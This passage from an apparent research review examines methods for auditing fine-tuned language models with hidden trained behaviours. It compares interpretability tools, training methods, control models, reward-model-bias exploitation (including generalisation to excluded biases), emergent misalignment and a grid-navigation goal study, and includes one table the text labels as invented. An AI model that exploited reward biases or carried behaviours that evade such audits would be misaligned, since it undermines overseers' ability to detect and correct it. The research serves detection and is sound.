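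These rates depend on the investigator as well as the tool. The investigator did not use text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool without scaffolding. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a tool's output lacked the evidence.

An error in the benchmark's first version shows how an effect of the training data can be mistaken for an effect of the algorithm. In about a fifth of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues scanned, the model wrote the user's next message after its own. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO, an algorithm that learns from examples labelled good or bad. The cause was the KTO training data, in which an average of 11.2% of pairs had a user's message in place of the model's response. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the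 share of responses with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

### Traces of the training data

Fine-tuning can leave a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the same 10,000 web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), then translated the averages into words and also used the averages as steering vectors. For a model fine-tuned on documents with false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes.

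They gave this information to an investigator and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. With five queries to each model, the investigator identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 queries.

The trace may be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict the documents better by always keeping the concept of baking active. In support of this, removing the trace made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's descriptions no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5. The extra text also made some models learn the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning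 for chat left little or no trace.

A trace may reflect more than the subject of the training text. One model was fine-tuned only on number sequences, but these gave it a preference for cats, and the difference in activations translated into "cat". The preference itself seems to have been readable from that difference, although the study included only one model of this kind.

### Separating the training procedure from the goal

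Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on documents that describe PRISM-4 as opposing AI regulation. An internal tool returns the word "regulation", and the investigator correctly guesses that the model opposes it. But the tool might have returned the same word if the documents had described PRISM-4 as neutral. If so, the tool detected only the subject of the training data, and the investigator guessed the model's position on it.

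To check this, the experimenter needs control models trained by the same method on the same subject, but without the behaviour. Their documents could describe PRISM-4 as neutral and some other model as opposed to regulation. The experimenter would first confirm from the control models' own responses that they don't oppose regulation. With invented results:

| Training data | Investigator reports opposition, models with the behaviour | Investigator reports opposition, control models | Difference |
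|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Conversations | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The tool distinguishes models with the behaviour from models without it better when they were trained on conversations than when they were trained on documents. In the first column, it reports the behaviour twice as often for models trained on documents, but most of those reports also occur when the behaviour is absent.

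The experimenter should also test the tool on models that acquired the behaviour in another way, such as by reinforcement learning from a numerical score. If the tool works only on models trained on documents, it may be detecting effects of the documents instead of the behaviour. It is more likely to be detecting the behaviour if it works after every training method and does not react to the control models. Only a choice test can show whether the behaviour serves a goal, so that test is still needed.

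*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that both favoured low doses for Asian patients. On the same medical question, an internal tool returned words related to "Asian" for both models, but returned "minimal" and "minimizing" for only one. The words related to "Asian" identify which patients the model treats differently, but only "minimal" and "minimizing" suggest how it treats them.

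### Equal behaviour, unequal readings

One training method may also instil a behaviour more strongly than another, and a stronger behaviour should be easier to find. AuditBench did not match its models for strength. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, matched theirs for three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including supervised fine-tuning on conversations or documents, and DPO. Some variants mixed in unrelated data, and in one the researchers inserted the new examples into the DPO stage of the model's original training.

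The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the methods produced each behaviour about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the variants were within 6 percentage points of the reference variant. They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens. The readings from these tools still varied substantially, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The most consistent pattern was that inserting the examples into the original DPO stage often made the behaviour harder to find.

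This is close to a direct test of Meredith's condition, with the training method as the group and the frequency of the behaviour as the trait, and the internal tools failed it. A calibration based on models trained on documents would not hold for models trained with DPO, and might not even hold for another behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models, called students, on conversations produced by the original ones, again matching the frequency of the behaviour. The behaviour was generally much harder to find with these tools in the students than in the original models. The students and some of the original models were all trained by supervised fine-tuning on conversations, so the algorithm alone can't explain the difference. Failing to find a behaviour with these tools is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it.

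Wang and colleagues compared algorithms on more closely matched data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases, related to a patient's gender, age or race. Supervised fine-tuning used the biased answer to each medical question as the target, while DPO used the same answer as the preferred one in a pair. They then kept only models that showed the bias often enough when the patient had the relevant feature and rarely enough otherwise. Among these, the DPO models scored 10 to 17 points higher on medical accuracy, on a scale where the base model scores 100.

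The tools' results correlated with how much ability the models retained, but the direction varied. Higher medical accuracy went with more relevant words from the Jacobian lens across models with the race bias (r = 0.49), while better chat quality went with fewer relevant words across models with the gender bias (r = −0.40). These correlations do not show that damage to the model changed the readings, but they make it risky to attribute a difference in readings between supervised fine-tuning and DPO to what each model learned to pursue.

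One of their techniques could help separate the two explanations. They scaled down fine-tuning's changes to the weights, moving the model partway back to the base model. For one DPO model with the age bias, scaling the changes to 80% of their full size left the rate of biased answers about the same. An experimenter could scale the changes in a supervised model and a DPO model until the two retained equal medical accuracy, then check that they still showed the bias equally often before comparing the readings.

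### Evidence that the method changes the goal

Even when models show a behaviour equally often, their readings may vary partly because the models learned different things. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that different training methods can produce such differences.

They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, which are networks that score responses during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to features such as chocolate in recipes or unnecessary decimal places in numbers. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 46 of the biases and excluded five others from this stage. A model that had learned to produce only the 46 features would fit this training as well as one that had learned to produce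 whatever reward models favour. The five excluded biases can distinguish these goals, because only the second gives the model a reason to exploit them.

Models trained with DPO on pairs of high-reward and low-reward responses exploited the excluded biases, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning on the high-reward responses alone did not. This resembles a choice test in which two algorithms, starting from the same model, lead to different results under a distribution shift. But DPO also used the low-reward responses, so the training data differed as well as the algorithm. Exploiting an excluded bias also doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, because the documents also describe language models that behave this way, and the model may be imitating them. Testing the model on a new bias described only in the prompt would help distinguish reward seeking from imitation.

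Comparisons with reinforcement learning come mainly from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can cause this too, when a grader rewards incorrect responses. The effect was stronger in models without safety training than in safety-trained ones, a pattern not seen with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the starting model may matter more for reinforcement learning. This would make sense, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies responses written elsewhere. A difference between the two algorithms in one starting model could therefore be absent in another.

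The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late, after performance on the narrow task has nearly stopped improving. Stopping early eliminated it while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. Matching two models on the task is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, since one may have trained long after its score levelled off. Experimenters should save versions of each model throughout training and compare how their behaviour changes.

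### A language model navigating a grid

The studies above test whether an investigator can describe a behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead tests how well the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, achieves an outcome. The model read grids as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square named in its instructions. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best moves available.

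The share of best moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a preference for one direction or corner, such as the PPO maze agents had.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without a door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key in about two thirds of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Training before the experiment can thus introduce a candidate goal that the instructions never mention.

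The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. One probe, a small nonlinear network, identified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached 39%. On average, the decoded position of the goal was less than two squares from the true one. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got all of the first five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

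The decoded maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, as if the model were heading for a slightly misplaced goal. This comparison serves a similar purpose to Everitt and colleagues' correction for limited capabilities. But some matches must be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. Comparing the same moves with maps decoded from a different grid would give a fair baseline.

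However, the model's moves agreed better overall with the real grid (87%) than with the decoded maps (82.5%), which is odd if the maps show what the model was acting on. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred estimate of each position to a single square. Allowing several candidate positions raised agreement above 87%, but it also makes more moves count as correct whatever the model represents.

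The timing of the measurement also affected the results. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a move. From before this reasoning to after it, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An experimenter who looked for the goal's position only after the reasoning might conclude that the model had lost track of the goal, even though the model was about to move towards it.

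Finally, the probes could read the map from a single layer, but replacing that layer's activations did not change the model's moves. Replacements changed the moves only when made in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Reading the map from a layer therefore did not show that the model used it there. All of these results come from one model. To compare training methods, an experimenter could fine-tune copies of it to reach the same square, some by supervised learning and others by reinforcement learning, then check whether the decoded maps predict each copy's mistakes equally well.
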